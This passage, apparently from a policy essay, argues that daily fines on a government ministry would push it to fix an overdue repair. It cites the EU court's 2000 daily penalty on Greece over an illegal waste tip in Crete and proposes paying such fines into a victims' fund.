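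A charge that begins before any attack is harder for officials to ignore. Greece ignored a 1992 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice against an illegal waste tip in Crete for eight years. In July 2000 the court ordered it to pay €20,000 for every day that it failed to deal with the tip, and Greece closed it within about a year. If the health ministry had to pay $10,000 for each day that its repair was overdue, it would owe $3.65 million after a year, more than the repair would cost. The finance ministry should pass this money to a fund for victims, because otherwise the government would only be paying itself.
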